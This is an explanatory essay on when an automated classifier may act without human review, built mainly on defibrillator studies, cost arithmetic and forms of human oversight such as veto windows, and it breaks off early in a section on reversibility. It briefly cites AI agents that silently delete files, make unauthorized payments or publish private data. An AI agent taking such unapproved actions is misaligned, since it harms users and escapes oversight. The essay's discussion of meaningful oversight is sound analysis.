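# Which consequential actions an automated classifier may trigger without human review

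## How a classifier's output becomes an action

A bedside heart monitor and an implanted defibrillator both read the heart's electrical signal and look for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. If the monitor detects it, an alarm sounds and a nurse or doctor decides what to do, while the defibrillator shocks the heart without anyone making a decision at that moment.

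Official descriptions make the same distinction between raising an alarm and acting. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which compiles the rules of US federal agencies, defines the heart monitor as a device that produces "a visible or audible signal or alarm" when an abnormal rhythm occurs. *How Do Defibrillators Work*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, explains that an implanted defibrillator tracks the heartbeat all the time and can send an electric charge when it detects a dangerous rhythm.

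Both machines contain a classifier, a program that sorts a case into a category, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The defibrillator's classifier output is also a trigger, meaning that it starts an action directly, while the monitor's output is an alert for a person to act on. Triggers are also used outside cardiology. An insulin pump can withhold a dose when it predicts low blood sugar, and an online platform can suspend an account before any employee has read the post that prompted the suspension.

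### From measurement to effect

An implanted defibrillator works through a chain of measurement, score, threshold, action and effect. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* (Ersoysal, Avcı and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings that one Turkish hospital used for 205 heart-failure patients with these devices. The device measures the time between successive heartbeats. Its score is the number of the last 40 intervals that were shorter than 300 milliseconds, which corresponds to a heart rate above 200 beats per minute. When the score reaches the threshold of 30, which takes about nine seconds, the device delivers two bursts of eight rapid pacing pulses and then, if the fast rhythm continues, up to five shocks at full energy. The effect is the heart's response, which the device also measures because it moves on to shocks only if pacing has failed.

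Between 170 and 200 beats per minute, the device monitors the rhythm and gives no treatment. Above 250, it checks only the last eight intervals, waits 2.5 seconds, paces while it charges and then shocks. The cardiologists chose these numbers in line with earlier studies to reduce unnecessary shocks, so the device's actions in an emergency depend on a good deal of human judgment made beforehand.

An action is consequential when a mistake about it makes somebody lose something that matters, such as health, money, liberty or privacy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes errors that are "costly or irreversible". Its examples involve AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf and may silently delete files, make an unauthorized payment or publish private data. Doing nothing can be just as consequential, as when a defibrillator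 makes a fatal error by staying idle during ventricular fibrillation.

### Four outcomes and the base rate

Any classifier that can act or hold back has four possible outcomes.

| | Action warranted | Action not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier acts** | Correct action | False positive |
| **Classifier does not act** | False negative | Correct inaction |

Sensitivity is the share of cases warranting action in which the classifier triggers one; the rest are false negatives. Specificity is the share of cases not warranting action in which the classifier triggers none; the rest are false positives. Lowering the threshold usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and raising it does the reverse.

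Someone on the receiving end of an action has a different concern, which is how likely it is that this particular action was right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of the classifier's triggers that are correct. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of all cases in which action is warranted:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

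Suppose a hypothetical program freezes bank cards it classifies as stolen, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% each. A bank first runs it on 10,000 cards whose owners have reported a strange charge, of which 2,000 are stolen. The program freezes 1,900 of the stolen cards and 400 of the others, so 83% of its freezes are correct. The bank then runs the same program on 10,000 ordinary cards, of which 100 are stolen. It freezes 95 stolen cards and 495 others, so only 16% of its freezes are correct. Catching every stolen card would raise that figure only to 17%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would raise it to about 91%. When a condition is rare, the share of correct actions depends mainly on how seldom the classifier flags cases that need no action.

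The same arithmetic applies to real devices such as the wearable defibrillator, a vest with skin electrodes for people whose risk of cardiac arrest may be temporary. *High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) reports on 456 wearers in Switzerland, whose vests gave 10,653 alarms. It examines the 2,996 episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, of which 111 (3.7%) were the dangerous rhythms the vest is meant to treat and 91% were electrical noise. Yet the registry contained no inappropriate shocks. The vest gives a warning before it shocks, and the wearer can cancel the shock.

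### Where a person can step in

That pause is a veto window, a delay in which a person can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. The vest vibrates, sounds a siren and warns bystanders aloud, and the earliest possible shock comes 30 seconds after the device recognizes the rhythm. A conscious wearer can hold off the shock by pressing a button, but an unconscious wearer cannot and receives it, as *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* explains. Pressing the button therefore shows that the patient is still awake, which the electrodes do not measure. This is useful even when the classifier is right. In 89 of the 111 true episodes in the Swiss registry, the dangerous rhythm persisted and the wearer, still conscious, held off the shock.

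False alarms from a wearable defibrillator can put patients at risk even when they don't lead to a shock. Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024), in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*, counted 3,019 false alarms among 78 of 134 patients in Berlin. Wearers stopped 61% of them by hand, and the rest ended on their own. None led to an inappropriate shock, but one patient stopped wearing the vest because of frequent false alarms and then died of sudden cardiac death.

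A veto window is one of four ways to arrange human review of a trigger:

| Arrangement | When a person looks | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the action | Nothing happens |
| Veto window | During a delay before the action | The action goes ahead |
| After-the-fact review | After the action, in all cases or a sample | The action stands |
| None | Never, for the individual action | The action stands |

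Prior approval and a veto window can look almost identical on a screen, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what causes the action. They call an approval requirement a "gate" because the process produces nothing without the person's contribution, and a veto a "switch" because the process runs by default and the person can only divert it. They point out that a well-known scale of automation levels treats this difference as one more small step. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human limited time to object.

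The difference between prior approval and a veto window matters most when the reviewer is asleep, overworked or absent. If the reviewer doesn't respond, a system that requires prior approval takes none of the warranted actions, while one with a veto window lets every false positive through. A designer choosing between them should therefore consider which error does less harm. Under either arrangement, the reviewer sees only the actions the classifier proposes, so nobody reviews the cases it wrongly left alone.

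After-the-fact review can cover those cases too, if the reviewers sample them. *Follow-up of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* describes usual care in which staff obtained each defibrillator's records every three months, several experts double-checked any debatable event, and the team discussed these events at a weekly meeting. These checks could not undo a shock the device had already delivered. Baum and Laux observe that periodic review of this kind corrects the system's future behaviour but does not change the decision already made. For them, it matters whether a decision has taken effect, not how much time has passed. A clerk who checks a day's decisions in one batch before any of them takes effect can still stop each one.

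Even the fourth arrangement leaves people some influence. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene. A person can still adjust the braking system's sensitivity and trigger distance in advance, much as the Turkish cardiologists did with their defibrillators.

### Why "human in the loop" says too little

People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for several of these arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to separate traditions that have since merged. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorizes consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses are used for further training. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists more roles, including setting a goal, confirming a transaction, inspecting the finished product and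 investigating an incident. It adds that an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible action has notified the person but given them no control.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the "in the loop" metaphor itself misleads. Keeping a friend "in the loop" means passing on information, usually without expecting the friend to do anything, whereas a control loop ends in an instruction to a machine. The phrase covers both meanings. Anyone assessing such a system first needs to know whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for an instruction to act, and the phrase leaves that open.

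An action can require a person without that person reviewing the classifier's decision. In *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two designs of the portable defibrillators found in airports and offices. Both analyse the patient's heart rhythm. If a shock is needed, a fully automated model delivers it without user intervention, while a semi-automated model prompts the user to press a button. The public versions are for laypeople with minimal training, who cannot judge whether the machine has read the heart correctly. The semi-automated design formally has prior approval, but although the bystander can check other things, such as whether anyone is touching the patient, they follow the machine on the diagnosis.

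Baum and Laux do not count someone as an overseer if they must click "approve" on every case but do so without real judgment. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws the same conclusion about any approval that has become routine. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for the wider pattern, in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive, all of which an organization can check. If a reviewer has never refused a proposal, either the classifier is extraordinarily good or the reviewer is not exercising real judgment, and the organization can find out which only by testing the review with known errors.

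### Closed-loop devices and the medical record

Some medical devices repeatedly measure a patient and adjust treatment without human intervention, whereas a bedside alarm relies on a nurse to respond. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a physiologic closed-loop controlled device as a medical device that automatically adjusts or maintains a physiologic variable, such as blood pressure, by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor that measures the patient. The effect of each action becomes part of the next measurement.

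The FDA's examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen, systems that regulate body temperature, and pumps that control insulin from glucose readings. Many of these compute a dose rather than a category, but they still use a threshold when they must start, stop or suspend treatment. The benefits of automation the FDA lists include treatment when time limits make manual control unsuitable, and relief for overloaded caregivers. The agency also warns that the user's role can shift from active to passive, and that people who rarely intervene may fail to notice when they should.

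Medicine has the longest regulated record of machines acting on people without prior review, and that record owes as much to law as to engineering. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) lists US classification rules for heart devices, with some entries dating from February 1980. Makers of automated external defibrillators must now obtain FDA approval before they sell a device and again before they change its design, manufacture or labelling. They must also file annual reports, and the agency reviews reports of malfunction and harm. Implanted defibrillators also add to the record by storing the rhythm that led to each treatment, so that cardiologists can later judge whether the treatment was appropriate. Two cardiologists did this for every patient in the Turkish study.

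AI systems in other fields have nothing comparable. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents of harm from public databases and found that the organizations providing or deploying the systems had reported fewer than 2% of them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Experience with medical devices is also a limited guide to general-purpose agents. A defibrillator reads one signal and chooses among a few actions, but Mitchell and colleagues stress that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do.

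Whether a classifier may trigger a consequential action without human review depends largely on how the harm of a false positive compares with that of a false negative, and on how much harm occurs while a case waits for a reviewer. Reversibility matters because reviewers can later repair only what can still be undone. Limits on the action also matter. A pump that can only withhold insulin for a fixed time can do less damage than one that can deliver any dose. The classifier's confidence has to match how often it is right. Unreviewed action should also be compared with review as people actually perform it, given the time, knowledge and attention they have.

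## Stakes and delay: why defibrillators shock without asking

A person in ventricular fibrillation dies within minutes unless a shock restores a working rhythm. Requiring a doctor's approval before a defibrillator fires would prevent the occasional unneeded shock, but it would delay every needed one. Whether the review is worth the delay depends on a few quantities, and the record of external, implanted and wearable defibrillators gives reasonable estimates of most of them.

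### What acting, asking and doing nothing cost

Let p be the probability that the action is warranted, given the classifier's measurements. A program can act, do nothing or refer the decision to a person, and each choice has an expected loss.

| Choice | Expected cost | Meaning of the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p) × F | F is the harm of a wrong action |
| Do nothing | p × M | M is the harm of a missed action |
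| Ask a person | R + p × D + E | R is the reviewer's time, D is the harm of delay to someone who needed the action, and E is the expected harm from the reviewer's own errors |

The program should choose the option with the lowest expected harm. If there is nobody to ask, it should act whenever p, the probability that action is needed, exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm of a wrong action and M is the harm of a missed one. If a missed action does nine times the harm of a wrong one, this threshold is 10%, so the program can be right to act even when the action is probably unnecessary.

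Asking makes sense only in a middle range, where the classifier is unsure. If R and E stay the same from case to case, asking beats doing nothing when p is above (R + E) / (M − D), and it beats acting when p is below (F − R − E) / (F + D). Some value of p meets both conditions only if

R + E < F × (M − D) / (F + M)

The right-hand side falls to zero as D, the harm from waiting for an answer, approaches M, the harm from never acting. When the two are equal, even a free reviewer who makes no mistakes is not worth consulting. The right-hand side also falls to zero as F does, because nobody needs to approve an action that can do no harm.

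This approach goes back to work on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a classifier that may decline to classify a case, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the model in which errors and refusals each carry a penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. If the penalty is 1 for an error of either kind and c for a refusal, the classifier answers yes when p is above 1 − c, answers no when p is below c, and declines in between. With c at 0.2, it declines every case with p from 20% to 80%. It does not need to distinguish a p of 88% from one of 96%, since the decision is the same. Chow's rule is the table above with F and M set to 1, R set to c, and no harm from delay or from reviewers' mistakes.

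In practice, the penalty for sending a case to a human reviewer is not fixed. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a program sends uncertain cases to a queue of experts, and the penalty for each includes the congestion it creates for later cases. The best threshold therefore changes with the time and the backlog. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), a program hands over a case only when the expert is less likely than the classifier to be wrong about it, and the expert's reliability may change from month to month. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates of p contain errors.

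### Cardiac arrest in numbers

For a patient in cardiac arrest, the main danger is delay. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004) puts the fall in survival at roughly 7% to 10% for every minute without a shock. Within a few minutes, fibrillation also tends to fade into asystole, in which the heart has no electrical activity and a shock is no use. The paper cites a study of 557 patients whose hearts stopped in hospital. Even there, the median wait for a first shock was one minute on monitored wards and five minutes elsewhere. On the monitored wards, 43% of patients left hospital alive, against 31% elsewhere, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

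The following numbers are illustrative, with harm measured in percentage points of survival. Suppose a patient in fibrillation has a 40% chance of surviving with a prompt shock and no chance without one, so M is 40. If a doctor on a video link needs two minutes to connect and read the rhythm, and the chance of survival falls by 8 points a minute, D is 16. An unneeded shock to someone already in cardiac arrest mainly interrupts chest compressions, so we set F at 2. We count the doctor's time and mistakes together as 0.5 points of harm.

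| Probability that a shock is warranted | Shock at once | Ask the doctor | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.04 | 16.2 | 39.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 8.5 | 20.0 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

On these figures, asking is the best choice only when the probability is between about 2% and 8%. The device should shock above that range and do nothing below it. If the two-minute delay did no harm and everything else stayed the same, asking would be best from about 1% to 75%.

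The numbers are invented, and the harm of a wrong shock is the easiest to dispute. If it were 20 points instead of 2, asking would be best up to a probability of about 54%, a far wider range. But for a patient at 98%, the loss from an immediate shock would be 0.4 points, while the loss from asking would still be about 16. The argument for shocking without asking therefore depends much more on the classifier being nearly always right when it calls for a shock than on the exact harm of a mistake.

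### How an external defibrillator reads a rhythm

An external defibrillator reads the heart's electrical signal through two adhesive pads on the chest and classifies it largely by the size, speed and regularity of the waves. Researchers test these machines against categories from the American Heart Association. Under these categories, the machine should shock ventricular fibrillation with waves larger than 200 microvolts and rapid ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, at 150 beats per minute or more. It should not shock a normal rhythm, other organized rhythms or asystole, which is defined as waves smaller than 100 microvolts for more than four seconds. "Fine" fibrillation, with waves between 100 and 200 microvolts, is a borderline category.

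Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, examined a defibrillator model that Paris firefighters used on 285 people in cardiac arrest in the DEFI 2022 clinical study. Some of the authors work for Schiller, which makes the defibrillator. Three emergency physicians read the recorded signals and decided what each rhythm had really been.

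Chest compressions distort the signal, so a conventional device waits until rescuers pause, usually every two minutes, and then needs about five seconds to analyse the rhythm. The Paris model also analyses the signal during compressions, 16 seconds at a time. If it finds a shockable rhythm after a minute has passed, it prompts the rescuers to stop and checks the clean signal for five seconds before it advises a shock.

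The device correctly advised a shock in 657 of 692 analyses of ventricular fibrillation, a sensitivity of 94.9%. Its specificity was 100% for normal rhythms, 99.7% for asystole and 99.3% for other rhythms that need no shock. Of the 667 shocks it advised, ten were wrong. Every patient had entered the study because the device advised a shock at its first analysis, so these figures don't measure how often a first analysis misses fibrillation.

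The two stages have very different error rates. During compressions, the device misclassified asystole as a shockable rhythm in 72 of 535 analyses, and 76 of 271 patients had at least one needless pause for a check. These pauses interrupted compressions for a median of ten seconds. But the check then rejected all 72 false alarms from asystole and 42 of 45 from organized rhythms. The check is a kind of review that uses a second measurement instead of a doctor, and it is worthwhile because it takes ten seconds instead of minutes.

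The heart association's performance goals require a sensitivity above 90% for ventricular fibrillation and a specificity above 99% for normal rhythms. The specificity goal is stricter, even though untreated fibrillation kills, because the device will analyse a missed rhythm again at the next pause but cannot undo a shock to a heart that was beating normally.

Children's hearts beat faster than adults', and their rhythms can look different. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, reviewed 1,600 recordings from children treated by the Paris Fire Brigade between 2010 and 2018, excluding those with electrical interference. The devices missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly called for a shock in 3 of 1,515 others. They recognized 71 of 73 cases of ordinary ventricular fibrillation. Most of the misses came from 12 borderline recordings, where the devices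 caught only three of six cases of fine fibrillation and two of six cases of rapid tachycardia. Some of these children had heart rates just below the device's limit of 150 beats a minute, and others had fibrillation so fast, above 500 a minute, that it resembled muscle noise. In the three false positives, the T wave, one part of each heartbeat, was so tall that the device counted every beat twice.

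The nine missed rhythms came from seven children. Five of them reached hospital alive, and two are known to have survived to go home. Of the three children with a false positive, two reached hospital alive and one went home. These outcomes cannot show how much harm either kind of error does, because there were so few children and there is no way of knowing how they would have done without the errors.

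The size limit below which a defibrillator ignores small waves trades unnecessary shocks against missed fibrillation. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest who had atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers that did not call for a shock in his case. The device at first correctly advised no shock. At the next check two minutes later, his lower chambers produced no beats, and only the small waves from the upper chambers remained. The device misclassified them as fine ventricular fibrillation and delivered a shock. It treated anything above 80 microvolts as a possible shockable rhythm, while other models set that limit between 100 and 200. A higher limit might have spared him the shock, but it would also miss more fine ventricular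 fibrillation, which the devices in Paris already missed in half the children who had it.

Hulleman and colleagues found the mistake only because they were analysing the recordings for research. They write that in ordinary practice nobody routinely retrieves the recordings, and doctors take a shock as evidence that the patient had ventricular fibrillation. A false positive can then mislead doctors about which treatment to give.

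### Who delivers the shock

Semi-automatic and fully automatic models can use the same classifier. The button on a semi-automatic model delays the shock by a few seconds and protects anyone touching the patient, but it does not provide a second check of the rhythm.

Hospitals can leave a fully automatic device connected to a patient who is still well. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias describe a European trial, led by Martínez-Rubio, that tested one such device on 117 patients. Doctors could set it to advise a shock or to deliver one, and could program a delay of 10 seconds to 10 minutes before each shock. During 1,240 hours of monitoring, it detected every dangerous rhythm, with a specificity of 97.6%, and responded in an average of 14.4 seconds. It ended all 35 sustained episodes that it treated, and the investigators recorded no complications.

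This machine keeps analysing the rhythm during the delay and cancels the shock if the heart recovers. In one recording, doctors had set a one-minute delay, the tachycardia stopped by itself after 24 seconds, and the machine gave no shock. A longer delay suits a rhythm that still pumps some blood, but it would make no sense in ventricular fibrillation.

### Why the pads go only on someone who has collapsed

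The DEFI 2022 figures come from people in cardiac arrest, among whom shockable rhythms are common. If 25% of the people the device examines need a shock, a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of 99.3% give a positive predictive value of about 98%, so only about one advised shock in 50 is wrong.

Now suppose the same device is used to screen the public, and 1 person in 10,000 needs a shock at that moment. Among a million people, the device would correctly advise a shock for about 95 and wrongly advise one for about 7,000, so its positive predictive value would be about 1%. Each wrong shock would also be far more harmful than a wrong shock in a cardiac arrest, because the person's heart would be working.

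Rescuers attach the pads only to someone who has collapsed, does not respond and is not breathing normally. A layperson can check for these signs within seconds, and doing so raises the share of cases in which a shock is warranted from almost zero to roughly one in four. Choosing whom to attach the pads to contributes more to the accuracy of the shock than pressing the button does.

Only about 5% of the children's recordings in Paris showed a shockable rhythm, but the devices had a specificity of 99.8%, so 76 of their 79 calls for a shock were right.

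### Wrong shocks from implanted defibrillators

An implanted defibrillator works without a bystander to confirm that the patient has collapsed. It has to pick out a few dangerous minutes from years of walking, sleeping and climbing stairs, and it makes more mistakes than an external defibrillator. The patient is usually awake when it delivers a shock by mistake. *Inappropriate ICD Shocks in Pediatric and Congenital Heart Disease Patients* describes these shocks as painful and disturbing, and links repeated shocks to anxiety and depression. Adults who have had an inappropriate shock are more likely to think about having the device switched off, which would leave them without protection.

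The classifier starts with the heart rate and how long it stays high. That alone cannot distinguish a dangerous rhythm from exercise, or from atrial fibrillation that drives the lower chambers fast. Fleeman and Aleong (2019), in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, explain the further tests that many devices apply:

- Onset: exercise speeds the heart up gradually, while ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly.
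- Stability: ventricular tachycardia is usually regular, and atrial fibrillation is not.
- Shape: the device compares each beat with a stored sample of the patient's normal beat. One manufacturer's version withholds treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match.

Stricter tests prevent more wrong shocks but also block more needed ones. In many devices, doctors can apply the tests only to moderately fast rhythms. At the highest heart rates, the device typically treats without them, because a missed shock would do more harm than another test could prevent.

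The MADIT II trial, which showed that preventive implants help some people survive after a heart attack, also gave an early measure of how often implanted defibrillators give wrong shocks. *Inappropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks in MADIT II* reports that 83 of 719 patients with implants (11.5%) had at least one wrong shock, and that 184 of 590 shock episodes (31%) were wrong. Atrial fibrillation triggered 44% of the wrong ones, other fast rhythms from above the heart's lower chambers 36%, and faulty sensing 20%. For a group of patients in routine care, the American College of Cardiology's *Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Shocks* (2011) gives cumulative rates of wrong shocks of 7% after one year, 13% after three and 18% after five.

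Rates of wrong shocks have fallen since. Leong, Arnold and Whinnett (2024), in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, estimate from more recent studies that 1.7% of patients with a conventional device receive a wrong shock each year, as do 2.6% of those whose device sits entirely under the skin. Over five years, that adds up to about 9% and 13%. Leong and colleagues suspect the true figures are higher, because patients in trials get better care and the wires that connect a device to the heart fail more often as they age.

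In MADIT II, patients who had received a wrong shock died at 2.29 times the rate of other patients. In the routine-care group, the risk of death was 1.6 times as high after a first wrong shock and 3.7 times as high after five. Cardiologists disagree about whether the shocks cause these deaths. If they do, F in the cost rule is much larger than the harm of pain and fright, and designers should accept more delay to avoid wrong shocks.

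*New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* offers both explanations of the MADIT II result. A shock might injure the heart muscle, disturb its rhythm or upset the circulation, but the patients who received wrong shocks were also more likely to have atrial fibrillation, which may accompany a sicker heart. Shocks from a broken wire can help separate the two explanations, because they deliver the same electricity for a reason unrelated to the patient's health. Fleeman and Aleong describe a study of 1,411 patients in which having repeated shocks set off by atrial fibrillation was associated with a higher risk of death, while having shocks from wire failure was not.

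Most of the raised mortality after a wrong shock probably comes from the patient's underlying illness. In heart-failure patients, *Prognostic importance of defibrillator shocks* found that the risk of death was 5.68 times as high after a correct shock and 1.98 times as high after a wrong one. The most common cause of death among patients who had received any shock was worsening heart failure. Leong and colleagues cite an analysis that combined five large trials and found no independent link between wrong shocks and death. However, all these findings compare patients who happened to differ, so they cannot rule out some harm from the treatment itself.

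### Waiting longer before treating

Doctors used to program implanted defibrillators to react fast. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* recounts that they knew short detection times and low rate limits produced more wrong shocks, but believed that only rapid treatment would prevent sudden death. In terms of the cost rule, they assumed D was very large for every fast rhythm.

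The PREPARE study tested that belief with 700 patients who had implants as a precaution and no history of dangerous rhythms. Their devices waited until 30 of the last 40 heartbeats were fast, checked for harmless fast rhythms, and tried painless bursts of pacing before a shock. According to MDedge's *ICD programming safely slashes needless shocks*, the investigators compared these patients with 691 people from two earlier trials, whose doctors had chosen the device settings themselves.

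*Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that 9% of the PREPARE patients received a shock in the first year, against 17% of the earlier patients. Shocks, fainting from abnormal rhythms and untreated dangerous rhythms together occurred 0.26 times per patient-year, against 0.69 in the earlier group. Despite the longer wait before a shock, fainting and untreated rhythms were no more common than before. But because the comparison group came from earlier trials, other changes in care might explain part of the improvement.

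MADIT-RIT removed that doubt by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three settings. One group had conventional programming. In the second, the device treated only rhythms of at least 200 beats per minute. In the third, it waited 60 seconds before treating rhythms of 170 to 199 beats per minute and 12 seconds at 200 to 249. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* (Ursaru, Costache and colleagues, 2022), which describes the use of the delayed settings at a Romanian hospital, gives the wait at 250 or more as 2.5 seconds. The device takes less time to confirm faster rhythms, at which the heart is likely to pump less blood.

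Compared with conventional programming, the high-rate setting cut the rate of wrong treatment (shocks or pacing) by 79%, and the delayed setting cut it by 76%. Deaths from any cause fell by 55% in the high-rate group. They also fell in the delayed group, though chance could explain that result. Fainting did not rise significantly in either group. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) calls this the first trial in which changing the programming alone reduced mortality.

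Because patients were assigned at random, the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to one group being sicker, so some of the treatments that conventional programming delivered were probably harmful. The trial does not show whether the shocks or the bursts of pacing caused the harm. Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, point out that pacing can turn a tachycardia the patient tolerates into a faster one or into ventricular fibrillation.

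Waiting helps because many fast rhythms stop by themselves. Noordman and colleagues cite a study in which about 35% of episodes of ventricular tachycardia did so. They therefore add "unnecessary" treatment to the usual division into appropriate and inappropriate. Treatment is unnecessary when the classifier has correctly identified a dangerous type of rhythm, but the patient is stable and the episode would have ended anyway. Counting only false positives leaves out these treatments and so understates the harm of acting early.

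Waiting, like asking a reviewer, causes an expected harm of p × D. But it needs no reviewer, because the next few seconds of heartbeats show whether the rhythm is continuing. A larger trial, ADVANCE III, compared waiting for 30 fast beats out of 40 with the standard 18 out of 24 in 1,902 patients, some of whom had already survived a dangerous rhythm. De Sensi and colleagues report 37% fewer treatments with the longer wait and no increase in fainting or deaths.

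Withholding treatment can also harm patients. Leong and colleagues cite case reports in which a slow ventricular tachycardia stayed below the treatment threshold, went unrecognized and led to worsening heart failure. They also describe implanted devices that failed to treat ventricular fibrillation despite working normally. In about 90% of those cases, the signal, often small and erratic, had not met the programmed criteria. In an autopsy study of sudden deaths, such failures accounted for 6.4% of the deaths among people with implants. Each condition added to prevent unneeded shocks can also block a needed one, and a patient who dies as a result cannot report the failure.

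### The wearable defibrillator's response buttons

The vest described earlier puts a person back into the decision by allowing half a minute for a veto. At the rates that Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias give, that delay lowers the chance of surviving cardiac arrest by only roughly 4 or 5 percentage points, much less than summoning a doctor would. The reviewer is already present and only has to be awake enough to press two buttons at the same time. Reviewers in other fields have to judge the machine's output, and how well they catch its errors is a separate question.

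The buttons stop many shocks. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European registry of 781 wearers, of whom ten received correct shocks for 13 episodes. Another 22 wearers used the buttons to hold off shocks in 47 episodes. Recordings showed that 23 of these episodes came from the upper chambers of the heart, so a shock would have been wrong. The other 24 were sustained ventricular tachycardia, for which a shock would have counted as correct, but the wearers were well enough to refuse it.

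Even with a veto, roughly two patients receive a wrong shock for every five who receive a correct one. In VEST, a randomized trial of the vest after a heart attack, 20 of the 1,524 patients assigned to wear it (1.3%) received a correct shock within about three months, and 9 (0.6%) received a wrong one. In SCD-PROTECT, a German study of 19,598 wearers, 1.3% received a correct treatment and 0.5% a wrong shock over about two months.

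Half a percent in two months is about 3% a year, somewhat more than the 1.7% that Leong and colleagues estimate for conventional implants. The comparison is rough, because the patients differ and few people wear a vest for a year. Skin electrodes pick up much more noise than a wire inside the heart, but the veto window seems to make a noisy classifier perform almost as well as a better one. It fails when the wearer does not press the buttons in time, perhaps because they are asleep or do not understand the alarm.

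In their October 2026 reappraisal, De Sensi and colleagues accept that the vest reliably detects and stops dangerous rhythms, but they doubt whether this makes people live longer. All 20 VEST patients who received correct shocks initially returned to a normal rhythm, but six of them had died by day 90. Earlier trials of defibrillators implanted soon after a heart attack found a similar pattern on a larger scale. In one, 12 patients with an implant died of abnormal rhythms, compared with 29 without one, but total deaths were almost the same in both groups because more patients with implants died of other causes.

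The reappraisal therefore warns against counting each correct shock as a life saved. The tachycardia might have stopped by itself, an ambulance might have arrived in time, or the patient might soon have died of heart failure. These possibilities lower M, the harm of a missed shock in the cost rule, for very ill patients and for rhythms that patients can tolerate. They hardly change M for ventricular fibrillation, which the reappraisal accepts is generally incompatible with sustained circulation.

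Another VEST analysis, which counted only the time patients actually wore their assigned vest, was more favourable, with 75% fewer deaths than in the comparison group. De Sensi and colleagues do not accept this as proof, because people who keep wearing an uncomfortable vest are probably also more careful about medicines and check-ups, and some patients took it off because they had become sicker. Of the 48 patients in the vest group who died, only 12 were wearing it when they died or when the event that led to their death occurred. A device that acts without asking still works only if the patient is willing to wear it, and frequent alarms make patients less willing.

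Noordman and colleagues propose giving people with implants a similar veto through a phone or smartwatch. The phone or watch would warn of an approaching shock or burst of pacing, and a patient who felt well could press a button to postpone it. The warning would also give patients time to stop a car or climb down a ladder. It would repeat every ten seconds during the first minute and less often after that, and above a certain heart rate the implant could treat even if the patient had pressed the button. The proposal has problems that the vest's makers largely avoid. The alarm might distract a driver, an anxious patient might not dare to refuse a shock, and a hacker or malicious bystander might block one the patient needs. The application is still hypothetical, but as with the vest, treatment would go ahead as it does now if the patient did not respond.

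## Reversibility: which actions can be undone, and by when

The cost rule treats F, the harm of a wrong action, as a single number, but the harm often depends on how soon the action is undone. If a bank wrongly freezes an account, the owner may never find out if the freeze is lifted an hour later, but may lose a home if it lasts until the rent is overdue.

Three questions settle how reversible an action is:

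- Can anyone restore the earlier state?
- What does restoring it cost, and who pays?
- Will somebody able to undo the action notice the mistake before the chance has passed?

| Action | What someone can restore | When the chance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator shock | Nothing | When the device fires |
| Withheld insulin dose | The insulin supply | When high blood sugar has made the patient ill |
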